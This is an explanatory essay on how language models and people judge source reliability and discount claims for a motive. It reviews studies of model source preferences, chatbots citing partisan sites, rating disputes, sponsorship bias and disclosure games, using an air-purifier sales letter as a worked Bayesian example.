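An assistant should rate the source first, which is easy to do, but 0.089 is still close to zero. Models also handled outside claims best on the kinds of questions they already answered well. That is unfortunate, because people usually hand over a document when they want information the model doesn't already have, such as details of a pilot in 40 classrooms.

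### Kinds of source, and the same source twice

The sites in that experiment were all news outlets. Models do make clear distinctions between broader kinds of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and came from different invented sources. The model had to choose which detail was right. The measure of preference is how much the source names change the model's choice:

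preference = probability of an answer with sources named − probability without

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, which fits the weakness for popularity in Learn2Discern.

A ranking like this is a reasonable starting point, but it can't replace checking a source's background. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favored *Pravda*.

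The ranking also broke down easily. The researchers set one government table against a rival version from social media, and varied how the rival version appeared:

| Social media version | Average shift in preference (points) | Which source models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table, naming two users | 6.2 | Government |

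This is nearly the opposite of how the models should weigh evidence. Suppose one user's report has a likelihood ratio of 2. Two users who found out independently give 2 × 2 = 4, but one user who posts the same table twice still gives 2. The models gave the duplicate almost as much weight as a second user, and gave the second user little weight when the table appeared only once.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, learned to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source competed with an unnamed one. A current assistant may be less easily swayed, because the models in these tests had to answer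 without reasoning first and some were very small.

A persuasive claim often appears in several places. The purifier company's 31% figure might be in the letter, on its website and in a local paper that reprinted its press release. An assistant should trace each copy back to whoever first produced the figure and count the original sources. In this example, all three copies come from the same one.

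An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), examined what convinces models when they have only the text to go on. It used real web pages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models of the time relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features of style that people care about, such as a neutral tone or scientific references.

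An assistant loses little by ignoring tone, because anyone can write neutrally. Treating relevance as a sign of reliability is more dangerous, because an author who wants to persuade will address the reader's exact question. The company wrote the purifier brief to answer "Should our district buy purifiers?", so the brief is probably more relevant to that question than any independent study of classroom air.

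### How far a good record carries

A source that has been right before deserves more trust, but mostly about similar things. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested whether six models limit their trust in this way. In an invented village, two men forecast each week whether the river will reach a certain level. A twenty-week log shows that one was right 18 times and the other 10, which is no better than guessing. The model then rates how likely a further claim is to be true when one of the men, or nobody, endorses it.

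Laplace's rule gives a rough standard for new river forecasts. The better forecaster, who was right 18 times out of 20, should be right (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 86%, of the time, and the weaker one 50%. The better forecaster's word should therefore count for about 36 percentage points more. The models gave it between 15.5 and 41.1 points more.

Guan then moved to the causes of local events. A summer fever, for example, might come from the goat pens on the east bank or from spirits at the burial ground.

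| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The figures are the extra points that a claim gained when the better forecaster endorsed it instead of the weaker one. Five models relied on the forecasters' records when judging claims about natural causes, but none relied on them much for claims about spiritual causes. This may be partly because the models gave spirits almost no chance to begin with. When Guan asked them to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, the gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of those five models and disappeared in Qwen.

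Guan focuses on the difference between natural and spiritual claims, but the results for natural causes matter more to a reader of sales letters. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence that someone knows what causes a fever, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the forecaster's word about as much weight on the fever and similar events as on the river.

When the forecaster said he got his results from a river spirit rather than a marked post in the water, the models gave his word on natural causes 5 to 18 points less weight, although his record was identical. This is sensible, because his method helps show what else he is likely to know.

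An excellent engineering record would make the purifier company more credible on C, the claim that its filters remove particles. It would be weak evidence that the company can count absences properly, and weaker evidence that it can separate the effect of a purifier from the effect of winter ending. An assistant should therefore check whether a source earned its good record in the kind of work that the claim depends on.

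### When readers can't see who is behind a source

Some publishers hide who they are. "Pink slime" websites look like local newspapers but belong to political groups. On 25 September 2026, *POLITICO* published an audit of how chatbots treat these sites, *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*, by analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

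| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot and Claude differ by one answer and the order in the middle of the table means little. The questions also involved the twelve sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions could be much lower. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks had published far more in that period, so the gap isn't good evidence that chatbots favour the left.

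The more important result is that in about 80 of the roughly 81 answers that passed on a partisan site's material, the chatbot didn't tell the user that the site was partisan. Often that information was available. The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May 2026, and by early August the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local newspaper, had reported that American Independent Media was behind it. The same report linked The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A chatbot that searched for the names of these sites could have found that report.

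Lateral reading doesn't always reveal who owns a site. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that ChatGPT used in its answers but Google's products did not promote. When a search finds no owner, the assistant should tell the user, because a real local newspaper usually names its editor and address.

NewsGuard has a financial interest in these results, because bad results for other chatbots help sell two of its products. One is a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini for $4.95 a month. The other is a chatbot, launched in June at $6 a month, that draws only on publishers NewsGuard rates as reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). The Admiralty code is useful here too, because we have only NewsGuard's word for the percentages, but other reporters have confirmed that such sites exist and that chatbots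 cite them. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, notes the Washington Post's finding that Copilot cited one obscure election site in 75% of its answers. Chatbots are not always worse than search engines, which failed more often in a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026).

### The objection that ratings are biased

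A model could avoid much of the work of judging a source by looking up its reliability score. NewsGuard has offered its scores to AI companies since 2023. Critics object that such scores will reflect the politics of whoever makes them, and that a chatbot trained on them will spread those politics to its users. Sibarium (2026) complains in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has accused the company of bias against conservative publications.

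In a January 2026 filing, NewsGuard replied that many major left-leaning outlets, such as MSNBC, score lower than comparable right-leaning ones, such as Fox News. In a lawsuit against the FTC the following month, NewsGuard added that it applies published, non-partisan criteria, and that the US Constitution would protect its ratings even if they were biased.

None of this shows whether the ratings are accurate. A few favourable pairs are a selective comparison, and a lower average score for conservative outlets wouldn't prove bias, because those outlets might be less accurate. Distinguishing bias from a real difference in accuracy requires comparing the scores with a measure that the raters don't control.

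The FTC closed its investigation in April 2026, after three advertising groups agreed not to collude in using news ratings, according to The Washington Times (2026). The critics also have interests of their own. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* recounts that Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, sent the FTC a 14-page comment during its review of an advertising merger. The final terms barred the merged company from using any outside news ratings.

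Comparing ratings with each other gives better evidence. Lin, Lasser and colleagues found in 2023 that several sets of ratings, made by different raters using different methods, broadly agreed about the same sites. One rater's bias is unlikely to explain that agreement, though a bias that most raters shared could. Pennycook and Rand addressed this possibility in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019) by asking ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but when the researchers weighted both parties equally, the public's ratings correlated 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

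That result supports using ratings to separate established newspapers from hoax sites. It doesn't show that a rater can rank two mainstream outlets correctly, which is what most of the political argument is about. A correlation across such different kinds of site can be high even if that ranking is wrong.

The objection also applies to Learn2Discern, because its reliability scores come from the same kind of ratings. If those ratings are unfair to some sites, a model that disagreed with them would look less discerning than it is. The finding that models don't fully use their own judgement is less open to this objection, because it is based on comparing their updates with the reliability scores the models themselves gave the sources.

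An assistant can avoid part of the dispute by reporting the facts behind a rating instead of the score. Users can check a claim like "A group aligned with the Republicans runs this site", which is also more informative than "45 out of 100". Ratings mainly cover news and information sites, so probably nobody has rated the purifier company, and the assistant would have to look for its past customers itself.

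## How far a motive should lower belief

Most readers will trust the purifier company's letter less because the company wants to sell purifiers. As a rough rule based on probability, a motive can reduce a report's weight as evidence, sometimes to nothing, but it rarely gives a reader grounds to believe the opposite.

### What the company's word is worth

Claim G, that the purifiers caused the fall, is too vague to calculate with, so this example uses a more exact hypothesis, that the purifiers made absences at least 10% lower than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the board gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.30 and then receives the company's favourable report. For now, the calculation leaves out the district's May figure and the impossible interval.

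The result depends on two probabilities. The hit rate is the probability of a favourable report if the hypothesis is true, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of one if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

posterior = (0.30 × hit rate) ÷ (0.30 × hit rate + 0.70 × false-alarm rate)

| Source of the report | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
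|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested tester | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| A company that publishes only its good pilots | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| A company that would say the same whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 |

The company's report leaves the board much less confident that the purifiers work than a disinterested tester's report would, but no less confident than it was before the letter came. A board member who lowers their estimate from 0.30 to 0.10 because the report came from the company is treating a wish to sell purifiers as evidence that they don't work. That would make sense only if companies with useless products sent favourable reports more often than companies with good ones.

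A false-alarm rate of about 0.7 makes sense if the company ran several pilots and reported only the best. If it ran only one, a policy of publishing only good results doesn't raise the rate, because a useless purifier still has a 0.2 chance of a lucky result. But if it ran five and wrote to the board about the best, the chance that at least one looked good is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. (The hit rate also rises, to almost 1, so the posterior would be 0.39.) Trying five ways of counting absences and reporting the best can have a similar effect. The board should therefore ask how many pilots the company has run and what happened in the others.

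### A ceiling on what a doubtful source can prove

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat the reliability of a source as a second unknown, alongside the truth of the claim. The reader averages over both possibilities:

false-alarm rate = (rate if the source is reliable × chance that it is reliable) + (rate if it is unreliable × chance that it is unreliable)

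The hit rate works the same way. Suppose a reliable company reports as a disinterested tester would, while an unreliable one sends a favourable report 90% of the time whatever the facts. If the board thinks there are 2 chances in 7 that this company is reliable, the false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 2/7 + 0.9 × 5/7 = 0.7. A reader who finds it hard to guess a false-alarm rate can instead estimate how likely the company is to be reliable, which is easier. A good record in similar work would raise that estimate.

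In this model, an impressive claim can raise belief only so far. Suppose the letter had described a perfect trial, one that never gives a wrong answer when run honestly. The hit rate would be 0.93 and the false-alarm rate 0.64, because an unreliable company would describe a perfect trial just as readily. The posterior would be 0.38, hardly more than the 0.36 for an ordinary pilot. The board would learn much more by having someone disinterested repeat the ordinary pilot, since a favourable result would then raise the posterior to 0.66.

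Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in roughly this way. They asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced someone should be by arguments such as "this drug is safe, because experiments found no side effects". The argument cited either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read it either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the students' answers, and the number had a larger effect when the source was *Science*, as the model predicts.

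Their other experiment is less reassuring. They gave 120 undergraduates a message promoting an invented energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. When the message relied on celebrity testimonials, the watchdog's version changed people's beliefs more. When it quoted scientific tests and percentages, the source made no significant difference. Hahn and colleagues consider this result compatible with their model, and with 20 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a difference. But readers of the spam email had only the sender's word that the percentages were true. If people do let figures make up for a doubtful source, sellers have a good reason to include statistical terms like "95% confidence interval" in their letters.

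### What the letter leaves out

The company doesn't mention a controlled trial comparing classrooms that have purifiers with similar classrooms that don't. A seller with a working product would often have run one and would want to cite it. Suppose the probability that the letter mentions no such trial is 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and the board's belief falls from 0.36 to about 0.22.

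The letter has lowered the board's belief below its initial 0.30, although every sentence in it favours the purifiers. The company's motive contributes to this, because a company that wants the sale would not forget to mention a controlled trial that supported its product. The same omission would mean little from a school nurse who mentioned the pilot in passing and might not think to bring up a trial.

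A source's silence about good evidence should lower belief more if the source would probably have mentioned such evidence had it existed. If the company were a new firm that could not afford a trial, the probability of silence might be 0.90 if the claim were true and 0.95 if it were false, and belief would fall only from 0.36 to 0.34. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) studied the same effect in reference letters. If a referee writes only that James is punctual and polite, readers may think less of him as a university applicant, because a referee who knew of better qualities would have mentioned them. The effect depends on the referee's expertise, since someone who has never taught James would not know of better qualities to mention.

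### Why honest sellers sometimes reveal everything

Economists have argued that silence should count for much more than this. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them, perhaps because of advertising laws. The buyer knows this and asks why any fact is missing.

Suppose that products have a quality from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and that every seller knows the quality of its own product. If all the sellers stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would then gain by revealing it. The remaining sellers would average 2, so those with a 3 would reveal it too. The average would then fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by revealing their quality, so buyers can safely assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.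 Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism" and shows that the salesman's best response to it is full disclosure.

The missing trial doesn't prove that the purifiers are useless, though this argument implies that it does. Milgrom points out that the model assumes the buyer can detect any withholding, as if the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A school board can't tell whether the company ran a controlled trial and hid the results or never ran one.

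That uncertainty lets sellers with bad test results pass as untested. Suppose only half of the sellers have tested their products, and buyers can't tell which half. The silent group then contains all the untested sellers, whose average quality is 3, and the tested sellers whose products are a 1 or a 2. The group's average is about 2.57, so a seller that knows its product is a 2 does better by keeping quiet. Silence should still lower a buyer's estimate, but not to the lowest rating, which is why the example uses 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1.

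Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A one-page letter is closer to this case. If the board learned that the company had run ten pilots and reported only one, it should assume that absences fell by no more than 31% in each of the other nine.

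Real readers are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed correctly. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Senders earned more by hiding a 2 because receivers tended to guess too high when they heard nothing.

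The receivers knew that senders almost never revealed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3, and so overestimated the chance that a hidden number was one of those. Play eventually matched the theory when Jin and colleagues had people switch between roles over 45 rounds and told both players the true number after each one. Without that feedback, play didn't match the theory, even for people who had played as senders and later saw overall disclosure rates. Someone who reads a sales letter rarely gets such feedback, because nobody tells them what the letter left out.

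The practical remedy is to ask, which makes silence easier to interpret. If the board asks the company for a comparison with classrooms that had no purifiers, a company with a good product has a strong reason to supply one. Suppose the chance of getting no comparison is now 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false. An evasive reply would take the board from 0.36 to about 0.12. (This replaces the earlier fall to 0.22, because counting both would count the same missing evidence twice.)

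### When words cost nothing

Milgrom's salesman can't lie. At the other extreme, which economists call cheap talk, a speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when both sides understand each other's incentives, an informed adviser can still convey something, but only a range that contains the truth. The ranges can be narrower when the two sides want more similar things.

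Suppose a consultant knows how many of a district's 100 classrooms would benefit from purifiers, and the board thinks every number is equally likely. The board wants to buy exactly that many, while the consultant wants it to buy 10 more. If the consultant names an exact number, the board will suspect that it is inflated and subtract 10, so the consultant will add 20, and so on. But the consultant can credibly say "fewer than 30" or "30 or more", and the board will buy the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If the true number is 30, the consultant wants the board to buy 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The consultant therefore prefers 15 when the true number is below 30 and 65 when it is above 30, and so has no reason to lie.

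With a bias of 2 classrooms instead of 10, the consultant could credibly use up to five ranges. With a bias of 25 or more, the board could learn nothing from any message. A seller who wants the board to buy as many purifiers as possible, whatever the truth, is in the same position, so the seller's unsupported assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed in laboratory experiments that speakers convey less as their interests diverge from their listeners', but they still revealed more than the theory predicts. A reader who gives a seller's word no weight may therefore be slightly too harsh.

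*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most communication falls between the two extremes, and this is true of most real documents. For each claim in the purifier brief, a reader can usefully ask what the company would risk by lying. The district could check F against its own attendance records, so the company would risk embarrassment if the figure were false. No record exists that would contradict G, so the company can assert it with almost no risk. The same motive should therefore reduce a reader's trust in G much more than in F.

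### Statements against interest

Suppose the company had written instead that its pilot found no benefit. The probability of an unfavourable report is 1 minus the probability of a favourable one, so the earlier figures already contain the answer:

| Report | From a disinterested tester | From the company |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Unfavourable | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The company's good news raises the board's belief by only 6 points, while its bad news lowers it by 17. Before the letter arrives, the board expects a favourable report with probability 0.76 (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.7). The two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each report is, must average to the prior of 0.30, or the board could predict which way its belief would move. Since the favourable report is more likely, it must move belief less than the unfavourable one.

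The company's bad news still counts for less here than a disinterested tester's because, in the model, an unreliable company sends an unfavourable report 10% of the time, even about a good product, which is a high estimate. If an unreliable company would never volunteer bad news, an admission shows that the company is reporting honestly, and the board should believe it as much as it would believe the tester, ending with a probability of 0.05.

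Writers know that admissions earn trust, so a small one may be part of the sales pitch. A company that concedes that its purifiers are "slightly noisy" risks very little, and the concession isn't evidence about absences. An admission counts if it could lose the company the sale, as "absences rose in 12 of the 40 classrooms" could. That sentence would also make the 31% average more believable, because a company inventing results would be unlikely to include it.

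### Whether citing a motive is a fallacy

Logic textbooks traditionally advise readers to judge an argument without considering who made it or why. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* classes fallacious attacks on a speaker as a form of it. Dismissing what people say by pointing to their job, wealth or connections is called a "circumstantial ad hominem".

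That advice is sound when the reader can check the argument without trusting anyone. The district's January absence rate is in a public table, so the reader doesn't need to know who quoted it. The advice doesn't help with F, where the company's word is the only evidence the board has.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, treats ad hominem attacks as arguments that may be good or bad and lists questions for telling which. For example, a parent tells a child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." The reply is reasonable if the child only doubts the parent's sincerity, but it is a fallacy to conclude that the health argument is worthless, since the parent might have good medical evidence.

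Two of Walton's questions are especially useful for sales letters. One is whether the argument depends on the arguer's credibility, which is true of F but not of B. The other is whether the critic wants to reject the claim outright or only give its supporter less credibility. The calculation with the purifiers supports Walton on this point and adds an estimate of how much less, which his questions don't provide.

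In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock goes further and denies that this is a fallacy. He defines a fallacy as a deceptive mistake in reasoning that people make fairly often. He agrees that it would be a mistake to take bias as proof that a claim is false, but argues that people who bring up motives rarely mean that. In one of his examples, a climate scientist used a slide to tell an audience that most critics of climate predictions had much to lose from a change in policy. When Hitchcock suggested that the point was to warn people to examine the critics' arguments carefully, the scientist agreed.

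The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often people make the crude version of the mistake. Hitchcock relies on a handful of published examples, which he interprets charitably. The experiment in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* gives him some support, since it found that people were extremely sensitive to whether evidence was relevant. But a reader who dismisses the purifier brief because "it's just marketing" has rejected A to D along with G, and that reaction doesn't seem rare.

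In *Bad logic, but good statistics*, Cook (2011) gives the Bayesian reply that a statement from an unreliable source isn't necessarily false, "though it is more likely to be false". This is right as a comparison with the same statement from a reliable source (the probability that it is true is 0.36, against 0.66), but the statement is not more likely to be false than it was before anyone spoke.

Cook also suggests using what we know about a speaker to set the prior, whereas Hahn and colleagues put it in the likelihood ratio. Either can work, but doing both counts the motive twice. If the board lowered its prior from 0.30 to 0.15 because the company is a seller and then also applied the ratio of 1.29, it would end at 0.18 instead of 0.36. It is clearer to set the prior from what is known about purifiers in general and account for the seller's motive only in the likelihood ratio.

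The Bayesian approach also counts against judging an argument separately from the person making it. Hahn and colleagues describe 2003 models by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which the content of a message can change a reader's view of its source. If several reports fit together well, the reader has more reason to think the sources reliable. By the same reasoning, the impossible interval should make a reader think less of the company's care with statistics, and that affects F too.

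All these probabilities are guesses, and a reader who dislikes the company can choose a false-alarm rate that produces the desired answer. But anyone who discounts a claim because of a motive has already made such a guess. Writing it down lets other people dispute it and see which guesses change the result much. Here, changing the false-alarm rate from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the posterior only from 0.36 to 0.39, so the board needn't argue about which of the two rates to use.

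### How much sponsorship shifts results

Medicine has the best evidence on how much motives distort findings, because researchers disclose who paid for many trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

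| Comparison of sponsored with other studies | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 63.5% of the sponsored ones did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

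That sounds like a modest distortion, but its effect on a reader's belief could be large or zero, depending on the cause. Companies may be getting good results for bad products. Or they may be choosing better products to test, in which case nobody has distorted anything. This table uses made-up figures that reproduce the ratio of 1.27 under each explanation:

| | Other studies | Sponsored, if bias explains the gap | Sponsored, if better products explain it |
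|---|---|---|---|
| Products that work | 50% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Favourable result when the product works | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Favourable result when it doesn't | 20% | 47% | 20% |
| Favourable results overall | 50% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a favourable result | 4 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Chance that the product works, given a favourable result | 80% | 63% | 91% |

Lundh and colleagues conclude that the cause is a bias that standard checks miss. Sponsored studies did no worse than others on methods such as random allocation, and they did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). But sound studies would also show no visible flaws, so this doesn't settle whether bias is responsible.

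Comparisons that hold the product constant are more telling. The article *Negative pressure wound therapy* cites a comparison in which industry-supported reviews reached more favourable conclusions than Cochrane reviews of the same drugs, so better drugs can't explain the difference. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of studies on cholesterol-lowering drugs, every company-sponsored study found the sponsor's own drug good value, even against competing statins. If two makers each find their own drug better value than the other's, at least one of them has misled its readers or made assumptions that suit its product. When every sponsor reaches a favourable verdict, that verdict has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change a reader's belief.

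The pattern isn't universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven studies of sponsorship in surgery, five of which found a link with positive outcomes and six of which did not. Some high figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials that industry funded alone and about 80% of those it funded jointly. Those figures don't include trials without industry funding, and doctors may cite successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones.

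A sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything. Medical Xpress (2017) lists the stages at which funding can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct, the analysis, the choice of results to report, and the "spin" in the conclusions. The purifier company could have counted absences honestly and still benefited from its choice of question, its winter start and the conclusion it added in G. Results and conclusions agree less in sponsored studies, which suggests giving more credit, in both kinds of document, to what the sponsor measured than to what it concluded.

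The board can't use these studies to calculate a correction to the 31%. Nineteen papers in the Cochrane review reported effect sizes, but these varied too much for the reviewers to combine. So the review shows how often results favour the sponsor but not how much sponsors exaggerate. Drug companies also work under regulators who require trials and inspect them. A purifier company writing to a school board probably has more freedom, though these studies didn't test that.

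### Rivals, critics and independent checks

People who argue against a product can have motives too. Suppose a firm that sells ventilation fans writes to the board that purifiers don't reduce absences. If the firm is as biased as the purifier company, it would send that letter with probability 0.7 when the hypothesis is true and 0.9 when it is false. Its letter alone would lower the board's belief from 0.30 to 0.25. The two letters together cancel exactly, leaving the board's belief at 0.30. If the board discounted the purifier company's letter but took the fan company's at face value, it would end up with the fan company's opinion.

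People can have motives other than money. A parents' group that has campaigned for clean air may want the purifiers to work, and a board member who promised to cut spending may want them to fail. But disagreement between interested parties can be useful, because each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Agreement between them is also informative. If the fan company admitted that purifiers reduce absences, it would be speaking against its own interest, and by the same figures the admission would raise the board's belief from 0.30 to 0.56.

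Once someone independent has checked a claim, the author's motive is no longer a reason to doubt it. If the district's attendance records show that absences in the 40 classrooms fell from 8.0% to 5.5%, the board can believe F however eager the company is to sell. But the motive is still a reason to doubt G, which also depends on how the company chose the classrooms and designed the pilot.

An honest author can also produce worthless evidence. If a charity with nothing to sell had run the same pilot and sincerely credited the purifiers, the 26% fall across the district would weaken its conclusion as much as it weakens the company's.

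## How models respond to motives in practice

A school board that pastes the purifier brief into an assistant needs the assistant to discount the company's claims by about the right amount. Many models can discount advice sensibly when a short scenario states who gains from what. They are much less reliable with realistic documents, where the motive is one detail among many, and some seem to favour their own developer.

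### How a listener reasons back from a motive

Researchers need a standard before they can say that a model discounts advice badly. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, proposed one that starts from what the speaker wants:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker imagines a trusting listener who will act on the advice, and usually recommends whichever option has the higher joint reward. The real listener knows this, and judges whether the option is good for them by comparing how likely the speaker would be to recommend it if it were good for them with how likely if it were bad.

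Suppose a speaker recommends a credit card that is equally likely to be better or worse for you than your current one. The better card is worth 1 to you and the worse one 0, and a referral bonus is worth 1 to the speaker. Let d be the joint reward to you and the speaker from the recommended card minus that from your current one. The speaker recommends the new card with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4d)), where the 4 sets how consistently the speaker follows the joint reward.

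A fairly selfish stranger has a λ of 0.2. With a bonus, d is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 if the new card is better for you and −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 if it is worse. The stranger therefore recommends a better card 98% of the time and a worse one 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.07, so your belief rises from 50% to 52%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

| Speaker | No bonus | Bonus if you sign up | Bonus only if the card is better for you |
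|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend (λ = 0.8) | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 69% | 52% | 76% |

The ordinary bonus "explains away" the recommendation by giving the speaker a reason to recommend the card regardless of its quality. It reduces the stranger's credibility far more than the friend's. Your belief never falls below the 50% you started with, which fits the rule that a motive can make a report worthless as evidence but rarely turns it into evidence against the claim.

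The last column shows why "distrust anyone who gets paid" is a poor rule. Suppose the purifier company agreed to be paid only if the district's own records showed a larger fall in classrooms with purifiers than in those without. Its wish for money would then make its confidence more believable.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 US adults judged recommendations of a credit card, a house and a medicine. In the credit card scenario, the speaker was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, with a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants' average answers correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99. Those figures somewhat overstate how well the model fits, because the researchers fitted three of its settings to the participants' answers and compared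 only 16 averages in each scenario. In a second experiment, with 555 people, incentives raised trust when speaker and listener shared the pay-off.

### Simple scenarios

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested language models against this standard.

The first experiment tested whether models separate advice from information that nobody meant to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both sides of a two-player game about estimating the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. Player 1 gets easy pictures, and Player 2 gets hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 sees a number from Player 1, which is either advice or an answer that Player 2 has "spied". Player 1 might distort the advice to win, but has no reason to distort an answer that is supposed to be private.

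Both models moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, and further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. People had done the same in an earlier version of the game, though the difference was small. They moved about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved further towards both advice and spied answers, going more than 60% of the way in three of four cases.

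In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave ten language models the credit card, house and medicine scenarios. Each model rated the recommended option for all 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how good each incentive was for the speaker. Wu and colleagues fed those ratings into the rational model and correlated its predictions with the language model's ratings of the option. A high correlation means that a language model's trust in advice follows from its own views about the speaker.

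| Model | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 |
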